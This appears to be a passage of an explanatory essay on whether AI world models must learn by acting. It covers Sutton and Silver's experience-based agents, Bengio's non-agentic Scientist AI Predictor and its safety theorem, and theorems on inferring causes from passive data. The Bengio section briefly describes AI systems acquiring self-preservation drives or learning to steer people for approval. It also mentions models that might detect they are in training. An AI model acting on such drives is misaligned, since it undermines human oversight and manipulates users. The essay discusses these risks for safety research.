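The theory is about what perceiving is, though, and doesn't specify how a perceiver acquires its mastery. One of O'Regan and Noë's examples is a missile guidance system, which has mastered aircraft tracking if it "knows" that speeding up enlarges the image of the plane and that turning shifts it. Engineers could program those rules in, or a network could learn them from a log of other missiles' manoeuvres and camera images. Researchers have run experiments on kittens and infants to test whether animals can acquire such rules without moving themselves.

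### Silver and Sutton's argument from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) direct their argument at large language models, which learn mainly from what people have written and from people's judgements of their answers. They accept that this training reproduces many human abilities, but they expect it to stop producing improvements. Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong system, and human data doesn't contain discoveries that people haven't made, such as new theorems.

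They propose agents that learn throughout long streams of interaction. Rewards would come from measured consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results. Today, a human rater usually judges which answer looks better before its consequences are known. The agent would plan with a world model that predicts the effects of its own actions. For example, a health assistant might predict how recommending a gym or a podcast would affect a user's sleep, then correct its model using the sleep data.

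Their leading example is AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems in a formal language. It began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks each step. This is good evidence that a system can produce valuable data that no person has written, but weaker evidence about world models, because the rules of proof are known in advance. Sutton himself drew this distinction in September 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from modelling the physical world, which "has to be learned".

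Silver and Sutton also argue from the history of science. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained it in terms of God. People replaced those explanations by forming hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. Silver and Sutton write that an agent without the same contact with reality will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

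That is a serious problem for a learner that has only people's opinions, but recorded observations are different. Johannes Kepler worked out from Tycho Brahe's measurements that Mars moves in an ellipse, and neither man could experiment on a planet. LeCun's video isn't human opinion either, since the way a ball falls on film doesn't depend on what the person filming it believed. So the argument applies to learning only from human judgement, and not to most passive data of the kind that V-JEPA 2 uses.

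### What keeps knowledge correct

In the interview with Patel, Sutton denied that language models have world models. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He defines knowledge as statements about the agent's own stream of sensations, actions and rewards. His slides for a Deep RL Course summarize this as "to know is to predict experience". The advantage is that the agent can test each statement against what it experiences next. A language model in use doesn't update its weights when it gets an unexpected reply.

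A learner benefits from checking its predictions against what happens next, but it does not always have to act to do so. A weather forecaster finds out every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right. Sutton's own definition includes knowledge of "which events will follow other events" alongside knowledge of what follows from an action. Continued observation is enough to learn the first kind, but somebody has to act for the second to be learned. A planner that had learned from the film of the wet road to brake hard would slide far more often than it expected, and if it kept learning, it would correct its estimate from its own failures.

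Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, gave a stronger reason in 2026. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia, they defended the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any one agent can represent because it contains many other agents. On this view, every model is a rough approximation and has to fit the part of the world where the agent is. No archive records the wear in a particular robot's motors or what a particular colleague is thinking today.

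Javed's best examples concern the body. People who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to do it by watching their feet. Javed also expects that if he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to pronounce "Paris", a different sound would come out. A learner can get the target sound from recordings of other speakers, but the muscle movements that produce it depend on the learner's own mouth.

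This makes a good case for collecting fresh data from the machine that will use the model. The machine would have to carry out the actions and learn from the results, but it would not have to choose the actions. A technician could put a new robot through a fixed set of movements each morning and retrain its model overnight. This becomes impractical with many robots, or when something breaks during the day, so the main source of such data is likely to be the robot's ordinary work.

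Sutton overstated the case on the same podcast when he said that nobody in the field had learned a model and then planned with it. V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel do this, as does MuZero, a game-playing system that Silver helped build. Javed immediately made the claim harder to refute by narrowing it to models built on abstractions that the system discovers for itself, rather than models of the next second or millisecond.

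### Replies in defence of human records

Patel told Sutton that imitation gives a system a starting point, because a model that has read a great deal will get some answers right from the outset and experience can then improve on those. Sutton replied that a starting belief has to be about some truth, and that predicting text provides none because there is no right thing to say. This reply underrates how much information text contains about the world. Conversations include the other person's answer, and laboratory reports include the result, so a model that predicts them has to predict some of what happened as well as what people chose to say. Experiments on language models are needed to determine how much causal knowledge a model gains that way.

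Patel also argued, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, that no one could reason out every step of hunting a seal in the Arctic, from making the bait to processing the food safely, or survive discovering them all alone. People instead copy their elders and make small changes. Sutton accepted this account, though he called such learning a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which humans share with squirrels. But it isn't small for a novice in the Arctic, who benefits from the elders' knowledge without repeating the failures behind it. That knowledge did come from action, but it was other people's action over many generations.

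Sequoia's hosts, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, made a similar point about school, where a child learns in a few years what took people thousands of years to work out. Sutton answered that no teacher can tell a child how to twitch each muscle. He is right about muscles, but the hosts were asking about mathematics and rockets. For those subjects, Javed agreed that machines should learn from human culture as part of their experience.

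On a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which are finite but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. AlphaProof fits the comparison, because it started from human proofs and then went far beyond them. By 2026 Sutton and Javed were close to this position. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning do not conflict in principle, although researchers who love prior knowledge have tended to neglect learning. Javed said that developers could pre-train as much as they wanted, and that the disagreement was about models that stop learning once people use them. Silver's new company takes a stricter position. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it is building a system that will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training.

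Silver and Sutton's agents learn about the world while pursuing rewards, but Sutton told Patel that an agent's model of what its actions do is "not learned from reward". The agent learns it by doing things and seeing what happens, and reward is a small but crucial part of what the model has to predict. A system could therefore correct its predictions against events without being rewarded for causing them.

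## Bengio's view that a scientist AI can learn from a fixed record

Sutton separates the world model from reward, but he still wants the agent to gather its own experience. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would instead learn only from records that stay fixed throughout training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan without equations, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives it a mathematical form.

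For safety reasons, Bengio wants a system that predicts what will happen without having a stake in it. Both papers warn that a system trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that a system rewarded for answers people approve of may learn to steer those people.

In his November 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said his model was an idealised scientist, but "a theoretical scientist not an experimental scientist", who tries to understand experimental data without planning the experiments. He compared the system to the laws of physics, which favour no state of the world over another. He also said that the system may use the data it receives in training, but that there must be no two-way interaction between it and the rest of the world. For example, it must not learn by reinforcement from errors found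 in its predictions after release.

Bengio imposes this condition to keep the system safe. Whether a system that meets it can learn an adequate world model is a separate question.

### What the Predictor estimates

The trained component, the Predictor, receives a statement y and a context x, and returns a probability Q(y | x). Training pushes that number towards

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

D_n is the dataset of n records. P_0, the prior, is a probability distribution over causal models, which are programs that specify what each variable depends on and how. The prior favours short programs, halving a program's probability for each extra bit of length. Updating on D_n raises the probability of the programs that fit the records and gives the Bayesian posterior, P_n. An ideal Predictor would answer a question by averaging the answers of all the causal models, weighted by their posterior probabilities.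 Because the models are causal, the question can include an intervention.

The film of the wet road shows how this works. Suppose that only two causal models are in contention. In one, the slide rates in the film are the real effects of braking: 36.5% for gentle and 17% for hard. In the other, an unseen wetness influences both the drivers and the slides, and the real effects are 22.5% and 45%. Both models reproduce the film exactly, so no amount of film can favour either. If they start out equally probable, the ideal answer for hard braking is

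0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 45% = 31%

and for gentle braking it is 29.5%. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that ordinary training can put all its trust in one of several equally good explanations. A network trained that way might report 17% for hard braking with full confidence. The Bayesian average avoids that mistake, but it gives a driver almost no reason to prefer either way of braking.

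Treating the two models as equally probable also gives the correct one too much probability, because a program that includes hidden wetness would probably be longer. If it were ten bits longer, the odds against the correct model would be 1,024 to 1, given only the film. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that including a hidden fact is justified when it explains records from many contexts. Wetness would also explain weather reports and puddles in other films, so a model of all these records might be shorter if it included wetness.

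No computer can average over every possible program, so a neural network has to approximate the average. The 2025 plan divides the work between a generator of theories and an "inference machine" that answers questions using them. That paper calls only the generator a world model, although the two parts together do what other researchers expect of one. In the 2026 version, a component called the Explainer proposes a set of statements that might help explain a query. The Predictor estimates their probabilities and can average over several such sets to refine its answer.

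### Keeping what people say apart from what is true

Much of the available text consists of claims, some of them false. Before training, a step called epistemic contextualisation would therefore rewrite every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proven statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain time and place. The 2026 paper gives the example of a Flat Earth Society page stating that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The dataset would record that the society stated this in 2025, and leave open whether it is true.

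The Predictor still has to estimate the probability that the claim itself is true. Whenever a record shows that someone asserted X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Users can then ask for the probability of X rather than what a person would say about X.

Suppose three people post online that hard braking is safer on the filmed road, and people are twice as likely to post this if it is true as if it is false. A model that imitates text would learn to repeat the claim, while the ideal Predictor would treat each post as modest evidence for the causal model in which the film's slide rates are real effects.

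Engineers then run a small trial in which a coin toss decides how each car brakes. Cars slide in 4 of 20 gentle stops and 9 of 20 hard ones, a result about 240 times as probable under the hidden-wetness model. The table shows how adding these records changes the ideal answers.

| Records | Probability that the film's rates are real effects | Slides if braking hard | Slides if braking gently |
|---|---|---|---|
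| Film only | 0.50 | 31% | 29.5% |
| Film and one post | 0.67 | 26% | 32% |
| Film and three independent posts | 0.89 | 20% | 35% |
| Film, three posts and the trial | 0.03 | 44% | 23% |

The posts make the answers worse because the people who wrote them had drawn the wrong conclusion from the same film. Forty coin-toss stops are enough to reverse this effect. The details attached to each communication act also matter. If two of the posters had copied the third, the three posts should count as one, and the probability should rise only to 0.67.

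The rewriting step has to classify data from an experiment as factual observations or communication acts. The engineers' raw measurements would be factual observations, but Bengio counts claims in scientific papers as communication acts. If the trial reached the dataset only as a published summary, the Predictor would also have to estimate how likely it is that the engineers really tossed coins. This is a reasonable precaution, but it would make many of the experiments in the record weaker evidence than the table suggests.

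Nobody can yet check how well the step works, because the 2026 paper lists requirements for it but gives no finished algorithm. The "ELK" in the title of Bengio's talk stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned about things that its training data never label. Asked which part of the programme might prove hard, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of statements about these things would drift, so that "X is true" might come to stand for something other than the truth of X.

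### Training that takes no account of consequences

Bengio and colleagues call the training consequence-invariant, meaning that no update may depend on the effects of the model's released answers. The rule covers the training error, how the software adjusts the network, and the choice among saved versions of the network.

A developer could easily break the rule when choosing among saved versions of a model. Suppose a company releases several versions of a model that publishes slide warnings, and after the winter keeps the one with the most accurate forecasts. That version may have done well because its warnings frightened people into driving more predictably. If so, the company would have selected a model for its influence on drivers without intending to. Under Bengio's rule, the company would have to choose using only the fixed dataset.

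The mathematical version of the rule uses a relabelling σ, which swaps possible futures that share the same past and are equally probable under the prior. Training must treat a Predictor Q and its relabelled counterpart σQ alike, so their training errors J must satisfy

J(Q) = J(σQ)

If J favoured Predictors that bring about one future over an equally probable one, swapping the two would change J, and the equation would no longer hold. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior P_n has the corresponding symmetry. They also say that this property is hard to test from outside a finished system, and that its exact relation to the plain-language rule needs more study.

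The rule does not stop the Predictor from forecasting the effects of its own answers. The design treats a released answer as an intervention, so a consistent forecast q has to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(the released answer is q))

For example, if publishing a slide probability of q would make people drive more carefully and change the real probability to 0.4 − 0.3q, the only forecast that would be correct once published is about 0.31. But to learn how its answers affect outcomes, the Predictor needs records of what happened when somebody released answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small test situations in which predictions influence outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset.

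The record is also fixed only during a single training run. If people later observe what the Predictor's answers led to, they may add those observations to a larger dataset and train a new Predictor on it. Of the four senses of acting, the design therefore needs interventions by somebody, allows the consequences of an earlier model's output to serve as evidence in a later run, and rules out using those consequences as a measure of success. This is closer to Sutton's position than it first appears, since he also holds that an agent doesn't learn its world model from reward. Bengio and Sutton differ more over how soon the learner should receive new evidence and who should gather it.

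### Why a fixed record might be enough

The 2025 paper's main argument for the system's competence is that describing how the world works takes far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, yet no computer can calculate perfect play, and strong play takes a large neural network. The equations of physics are short, but using them to predict how a group of molecules will behave may require a great deal of computation. A learner would need only enough real data to identify the theory.

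The system could produce the rest of its training data itself. It would sample causal models, run them to generate imaginary cases, and train the inference machine on those cases. Bengio and colleagues compare this with AlphaGo, which surpassed human players by training on games generated from the rules. Only computing power limits the number of imaginary cases, and they can also cover emergencies that are rare in real records.

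The Go example leaves out the difficult step of discovering the rules, because programmers gave them to AlphaGo. A system that learns from records has to discover the rules itself. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods that use an explicit model lead the field in games, where the model is known, but have generally done less well where a system has to learn the model. Imaginary cases do not help a system discover the rules. A million simulations based on the wrong model of the wet road would all show that hard braking is safer.

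In their physics example, Bengio and colleagues write that a relatively small number of well-chosen experiments could, in principle, determine the laws of physics. But a dataset of the same size that nobody designed for the purpose might not, just as the film doesn't determine the effects of braking. A learner needs less data when the theories are short, but the data still have to distinguish between the rival theories.

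People have, however, already carried out many well-chosen experiments. The dataset would include observations from medical studies, measurements that other scientists have replicated, and logs of earlier tool use, from which the Predictor could learn what a database search or a simulation tends to return. This is the most convincing of the reasons, because it supplies what the film lacks. A learner that has never acted in the world can use the results of experiments, but on questions nobody has tested, it depends on what can be inferred from ordinary observations under theorems about causal structure.

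Even a sufficient record would not guarantee that the system finds the right theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, because a high peak can go unnoticed until the search reaches it. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories to evaluate. It would then not miss ideas that people have already had, but it would still have to find new ones through its own search. Researchers have so far used the proposed search methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than today's leading models.

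### The objection that a competitive system has to act

In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues raise the objection that their design, which lacks agency, might lose out to systems that have it. According to the objection, a competitive system has to run experiments, gather information, ask targeted questions and adapt as it works, and using tools often involves a planning loop, which looks like agency.

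They reply that the component that has to stay honest need not be the one that acts. People can run the experiments, or a scaffold can search databases and call other programs. The scaffold is ordinary code around the Predictor that follows explicit rules people can inspect. Its findings go through contextualisation and then become part of the context x for the next question. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, it should be judged by whether it lowers the training error J, not by its effect on the world. The experiment loop outlined in the 2025 paper follows the same principle, with a model proposing experiments and people carrying them out.

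*AI Safety (2026)* gives a software example of this division of labour. An agent proposes to install a patch, and the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms before the agent acts. The design also includes independent checks around the Predictor, so that the system's safety doesn't depend on the Predictor's forecasts alone.

Bengio and colleagues claim only that the acting can take place outside the part that learns, not that a system can learn everything it needs while nobody acts. The coin-toss trial supports them, since its results are equally informative whoever presses the brake.

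They caution that training the Predictor on its own interactions, with feedback from their consequences, "leaves the setting analyzed here" and brings back the selection pressure that the design is meant to remove. Their safety argument therefore doesn't support the kind of agent that Silver and Sutton propose. It covers one training run on one dataset, so it also doesn't directly apply to a company that adds each day's results to the record and retrains every night.

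The most relevant outside criticism of the claim to competence is Sutton and Javed's "big world" argument, which is about AI in general. It implies that a model has to keep adjusting to the place where it works, whereas a Predictor stops learning when its training ends. Bengio's design partly addresses this, because new measurements can enter through the context. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, needed information about its camera's position relative to its arm. In a case like this, a scaffold could make some test movements and pass the results to the Predictor without changing the network.

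This works less well as experience builds up. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, and the mathematics assumes queries of limited length. A robot that worked for months would collect more measurements than fit into a query, and the Predictor could learn from the rest only by being retrained. Whether the design could compete with a system that learns continuously might then depend on the cost of frequent retraining.

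Movement is another problem, because the Predictor works with statements in language, mathematics or code. One can write every sensor reading as a statement, but skills such as balancing don't reduce easily to short theories. Where no compact theory works, the 2025 paper allows the theory generator to specify a specialised machine-learning predictor as a last resort, but a robot might need one all the time. The design looks better suited to medicine or chemistry, where people already state their questions in words and can wait for an answer.

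### Proofs, assumptions and experiments

The central theorem of the 2026 paper concerns safety. It defines a Predictor as dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind a guardrail that withholds those it considers risky, would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. At any point in training, the theorem states,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But Bengio and colleagues say neither number can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot's guardrail has to make 10,000 specific mistakes,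 each with a 1 in 100 chance. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of making them all is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure as a rough guide, and the theorem does not assume independence.

The theorem compares the Predictor with the posterior P_n, not with the truth. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem does not settle whether the dataset contains enough information to recognise a hazard. Given only the film, a Predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still assign almost equal probabilities to hard and gentle braking.

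They also prove that confident errors become rare with enough training. An example of such an error is a Predictor giving a probability above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90. The proof takes only a few lines, because it assumes that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the questions users ask. The claim to competence rests on that assumption and on several others:

- Some causal model that the system can express is correct.
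- As the dataset grows, it comes to reveal as much about the true causal model as all observable facts together could.
- The causal mechanisms behind future events have already been at work in the past.
- With enough data and computing power, the Predictor interprets statements as people intend them.

The assumption about the growing dataset matters most for whether a learner has to act, because it takes for granted that the record will become informative enough, and the mathematics doesn't show how that happens. A fact counts as observable if it had any chance of entering the record, even if it never does. So if engineers might have run a braking trial but never did, the film alone would not meet the assumption, however long it ran.

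LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the July announcement of the paper, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. It proposes experiments to test those assumptions but reports no results. LawZero's *Research* page presents an earlier experimental paper by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues on existing language models. They disturbed the internal activations of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence, then asked the models which sentence had been affected. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. This finding is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training, but it is not evidence of how well a Scientist AI would predict.

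Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on contextualised data for an early indication of whether the approach improves safety and reasoning. They would also check whether a Predictor gives consistent answers when a question is paraphrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "someone wrote X" from "X is true". Those checks would show whether it understands the questions. To test whether a fixed record is enough, researchers would also have to ask the Predictor about interventions whose results they had left out of the record, and compare its answers with what happened.

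## What recorded data can and cannot reveal about causes

Bengio's design needs recorded data that eventually distinguish the true causal model from its rivals. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have proved theorems about when that can happen. Most of these theorems assume unlimited data, so adding more data of the same kind doesn't overcome the limits they establish.

### One model, three kinds of answer

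The levels of seeing, doing and imagining come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and researchers also call them association, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, derive all three from a single object, the structural causal model. For each recorded variable, the model contains a function

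v ← f(pa, u)

Here pa stands for the values of the variable's direct causes and u for unrecorded background factors. Passive data show what happens when all the functions run undisturbed. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its function with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. To answer a question about a past case, one keeps that case's background factors and runs the altered functions again.

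One example involves a drug for a disease that a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to. Doctors can't observe this resistance, but nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest. Every resistant patient who takes it survives, and every other patient who takes it dies.

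In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But only 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug would have saved about 2% of the patients who died without taking it. The drug looks good in the records because the doctors were good at choosing who should get it.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

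Anyone who knows the functions can calculate all these figures, but the records alone are not enough, because other functions would have produced the same records. In one rival model, survival depends on the background factors behind each prescription instead of on the drug. Every patient has the same blood pressure, prescription and outcome as before, but the drug does nothing, so 44% of patients survive whether everyone takes it or nobody does.

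The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that for every structural causal model, another fits the passive data equally well but disagrees about some intervention. Similarly, for almost every model, another agrees about all interventions but disagrees about some counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had things been different. The exceptions, such as a model in which one variable always copies another, have zero probability of being drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models.

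A lack of correlation is not a reliable guide to causes either. Treatment and recovery can be statistically independent in the recorded data even though treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. This happens if the patients whom the treatment would help are among those who never get it. Even a perfect randomised trial that finds no average effect cannot distinguish a treatment that does nothing from one that saves half the patients and kills the other half.

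Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem still allows learning about causes from passive data, but only if the learner combines the data with some knowledge of the causal model. They quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan, "no causes-in, no causes-out". Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that the field needs assumptions beyond those for analysing associations.

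### Three lamps and one intervention

Suppose a camera photographs a panel with three lamps, X, Y and Z, at intervals too long to show which lamp changed first. Y is on in half of the 1,000 pictures it takes. All three lamps are in the same state in 720 pictures, only Z differs in 180, only X differs in 80, and both X and Z differ from Y in 20. So X matches Y in 90% of the pictures, and Z matches Y in 80%.

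Three wirings would produce these pictures equally well. X might influence Y, which influences Z (X→Y→Z). Z might influence Y, which influences X (X←Y←Z). Or Y might influence both X and Z (X←Y→Z). Under each wiring, X and Z match 74% of the time, and once we know the state of Y, knowing the state of X doesn't help us predict Z.

The table shows what would happen if someone held Y on.

| Wiring | X is on | Z is on |
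|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z | 50% | 80% |
| X←Y←Z | 90% | 50% |
| X←Y→Z | 90% | 80% |

Repeating this one intervention enough times to estimate the percentages identifies the wiring. Holding X on would be less useful because it would affect the other lamps under X→Y→Z but not under either of the other two wirings.

Causal graphs that imply the same pattern of dependence and independence are called Markov equivalent. The pictures do rule out a fourth wiring, X→Y←Z, which is not equivalent to the other three. Under that wiring, X and Z would be unrelated across all the pictures and related only among pictures in which Y had the same state.

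In *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (2004), Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines sort the 25 loop-free graphs on three variables into 11 classes, grouping graphs that passive data cannot tell apart. Only four classes contain a single graph, so passive data identify the true graph in four of the 25 cases. The six graphs that directly link every pair of variables all fall into one class, and for these the data don't show the direction of any link.

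Even this much depends on assuming that there is no feedback and that there are no unrecorded common causes. The graph must also be "faithful" to the data, which means that no dependence disappears because two causal routes cancel exactly.

### How many experiments it takes

Eberhardt and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions above and with perfect data, nine experiments are enough to find the graph for ten genes. They calculate that testing every pair of genes while holding the other eight fixed, at each combination of values in turn, could take 295,245 experiments if each gene's activity can be high, medium or low.

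Working out the causal links among N variables takes at most N − 1 experiments if each experiment randomises one variable, so 100 variables need at most 99. Any variable that varies with the randomised one must be an effect of it. The dependences among the remaining variables show which of them are directly linked. After N − 1 experiments, only one variable has never been randomised, and the experiments on its neighbours have already revealed the direction of its links.

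A learner that picks each experiment after seeing the previous results cannot improve on this worst case. It may do better in easier cases, because a lucky first experiment, such as holding lamp Y on, can be enough.

Randomising several variables at once saves far more. In Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, the number falls to

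⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1

which is 7 for N = 100. The brackets mean rounding down.

The experiments can be scheduled by numbering the 100 variables from 0 to 99 in binary, which takes seven digits, and assigning one experiment to each digit. Each experiment randomises the variables that have a 1 in its digit's place. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises exactly one of them and shows whether the other responds.

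For example, variables 5 (0000101) and 13 (0001101) differ only in the fourth digit. The experiment for that digit shows whether 13 affects 5. Both have 0 as their first digit, so the experiment for the first digit leaves both alone and shows whether they are directly linked. If they are linked and 13 doesn't affect 5, then 5 must affect 13.

If an experimenter can randomise at most two of the 100 variables at a time, the formula in the 2012 paper gives 74 experiments. The bounds don't cover unrecorded common causes, for which Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that 100 experiments on single variables, or about 14 on many variables at once, would be enough. They also note that their counts leave out the repetitions each experiment needs to detect weak effects, and that an experiment may cost more if it disturbs more variables.

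An experimenter can plan all seven experiments in the binary schedule before seeing any result, so a fixed archive could contain the whole set.

### When the variables have to be learned from pixels

Data on lamps and genes comes as separate, named variables, but a camera records only pixels, so a learner that starts from images has to identify the variables as well as the causal links between them.

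One version of this problem is independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover unrelated hidden sources from recordings that mix them. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that if the mixing can take any form, there are always infinitely many solutions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains that this is because, for any two variables x₁ and x₂, one can construct a function of both that is independent of x₁.

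Suppose we record people's heights and weights, then rank each person's weight among people of the same height. The ranks are spread evenly at every height, so they carry no information about height. Height and this rank therefore qualify as two independent sources. Weight and a person's height rank among people of the same weight also qualify, so independence alone gives no reason to prefer either pair.

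Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor in the scene, such as an object's position or colour, changes only one of the learned numbers. Their theorem covers two or more independent factors z. It shows that infinitely many reversible functions f leave the overall distribution of the factors unchanged while mixing them all together:

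∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u

Suppose the position of a white square on a screen follows the same bell curve horizontally and vertically. One model might describe the position by distances across and up, and another by distances along the two diagonals. Both models generate the same images with the same frequencies, so no collection of images can show which description is right.

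Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to affect how well a model separated those factors more than the method did. They found no reliable way to recognise a well-disentangled model without labels for the true factors.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real scenes have structure that a suitable model might exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) accepts that some models may naturally settle on the right factors in practice. The theorem also concerns unordered images, so it doesn't show that LeCun's first stage, which uses video, must fail. Hyvärinen's *Publications* lists later methods that provably recover independent components by making assumptions about how the components vary over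 time.

How much the problem matters depends on what the world model is for. A model that describes the square by diagonals can predict the effect of a push as accurately, because one description converts exactly into the other. A planner that compares whole representations with a goal picture, as V-JEPA 2-AC's does, does not need separate factors. Separate factors matter when someone asks what would happen if one thing changed and everything else stayed the same, because the answer depends on which variables count as "everything else".

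### Factors that an agent can control separately

*Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) uses action to choose between such descriptions. The paper came from Bengio's circle, and he co-authored the 2018 version, *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues).

The method starts from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Any reversible scrambling of those numbers gives an equally good reconstruction if the second half of the network unscrambles them. To remove this freedom, the training also rewards selectivity:

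sel(s, a, k) = E[ |fₖ(s′) − fₖ(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)| ]

Here s is the image before action a, s′ is the image after it, and fₖ is the k-th number. Selectivity reaches 1 when the action changes only that number. The system learns a separate way of acting for each number, with selectivity as the reward.

If the white square moves one step to the right, its horizontal coordinate changes by 1 and its vertical coordinate by 0, so the selectivity of the horizontal coordinate is 1. If position is instead measured along the diagonals, the same move changes both coordinates by 0.71, and the selectivity of each is 1/2. The action therefore distinguishes between the two coordinate systems, which no number of still images could do.

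In the simplest experiment, an agent moved a small square up, down, left and right on a 12-by-12-pixel grid. The network learned the square's two coordinates without being given them, whereas a plain autoencoder reconstructed the images without isolating the coordinates. The method still worked when up to half the actions failed or turned into random ones. In a second experiment, where two handwritten digits moved independently, selectivity was enough to recover all four coordinates without the reconstruction error.

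The method finds the things that a particular agent can change separately, so its results depend on which actions are available. If the agent could move the square only diagonally, the diagonal coordinates would have a selectivity of 1 and the method would favor them. This makes the method useful for control, but the description it produces may not suit other agents. Selectivity also can't isolate something beyond the agent's influence, such as the weather, which is why the full method keeps the reconstruction error.

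The agent in these experiments chose its moves, carried them out and learned from the results. A later algorithm, presented in *From Pixels to Factors* (2025), learns from a dataset in which each record consists of an image, an action and the next image. The paper proves that, under certain regularity and variability conditions, each variable the algorithm learns corresponds to one true controllable factor, up to a smooth and reversible change of scale. The theorem requires a record of someone's actions, but they don't have to be the learner's own.

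### Learning causes from records without acting

Knowing part of the causal structure can be enough. In the drug example, blood pressure is in the records. Suppose we also know that nothing else influences both the prescription and survival. Among patients who took the drug, everyone with high blood pressure survived, as did 1.6% of the others. High blood pressure affects 23.75% of all patients, so the adjustment formula gives

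P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.2375 × 100% + 0.7625 × 1.6% = 25%

This is the correct interventional figure, obtained without a trial. But the rival model, in which the drug has no effect, fits the same records, so the figure is only as reliable as our knowledge of how doctors prescribe.

Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for deriving such formulas from a causal graph. The rules can sometimes deal with an unrecorded common cause. Suppose a hidden gene influences both smoking and cancer, smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene has no other effect on tar. Then the records show how smoking affects tar, and they also show how tar affects cancer once we compare people with the same smoking habits. Combining the two gives

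P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

where x is smoking, m is tar and y is cancer. If smoking also causes cancer by a route that bypasses tar, the formula gives the wrong answer.

Under some assumptions about noise, recorded data can reveal the direction of an effect. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that if two variables have a linear relationship and all the noise follows bell curves, nothing in the data shows which is the cause. With other kinds of noise, the data can show this. Let X be the roll of a die and let Y be X plus 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss. Y has the same scatter for every value of X. But when Y is 1, X must be 1, while when Y is 4, X could be 3 or 4. The scatter of X therefore depends on Y, so an equation in which Y plus independent noise determines X doesn't fit.

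Recorded data can include interventions that nobody planned. If lightning burns out lamp Y while the camera is running, the later pictures show what happens under do(Y = off). We still need a reason to believe that the lightning did not affect X or Z except through Y.

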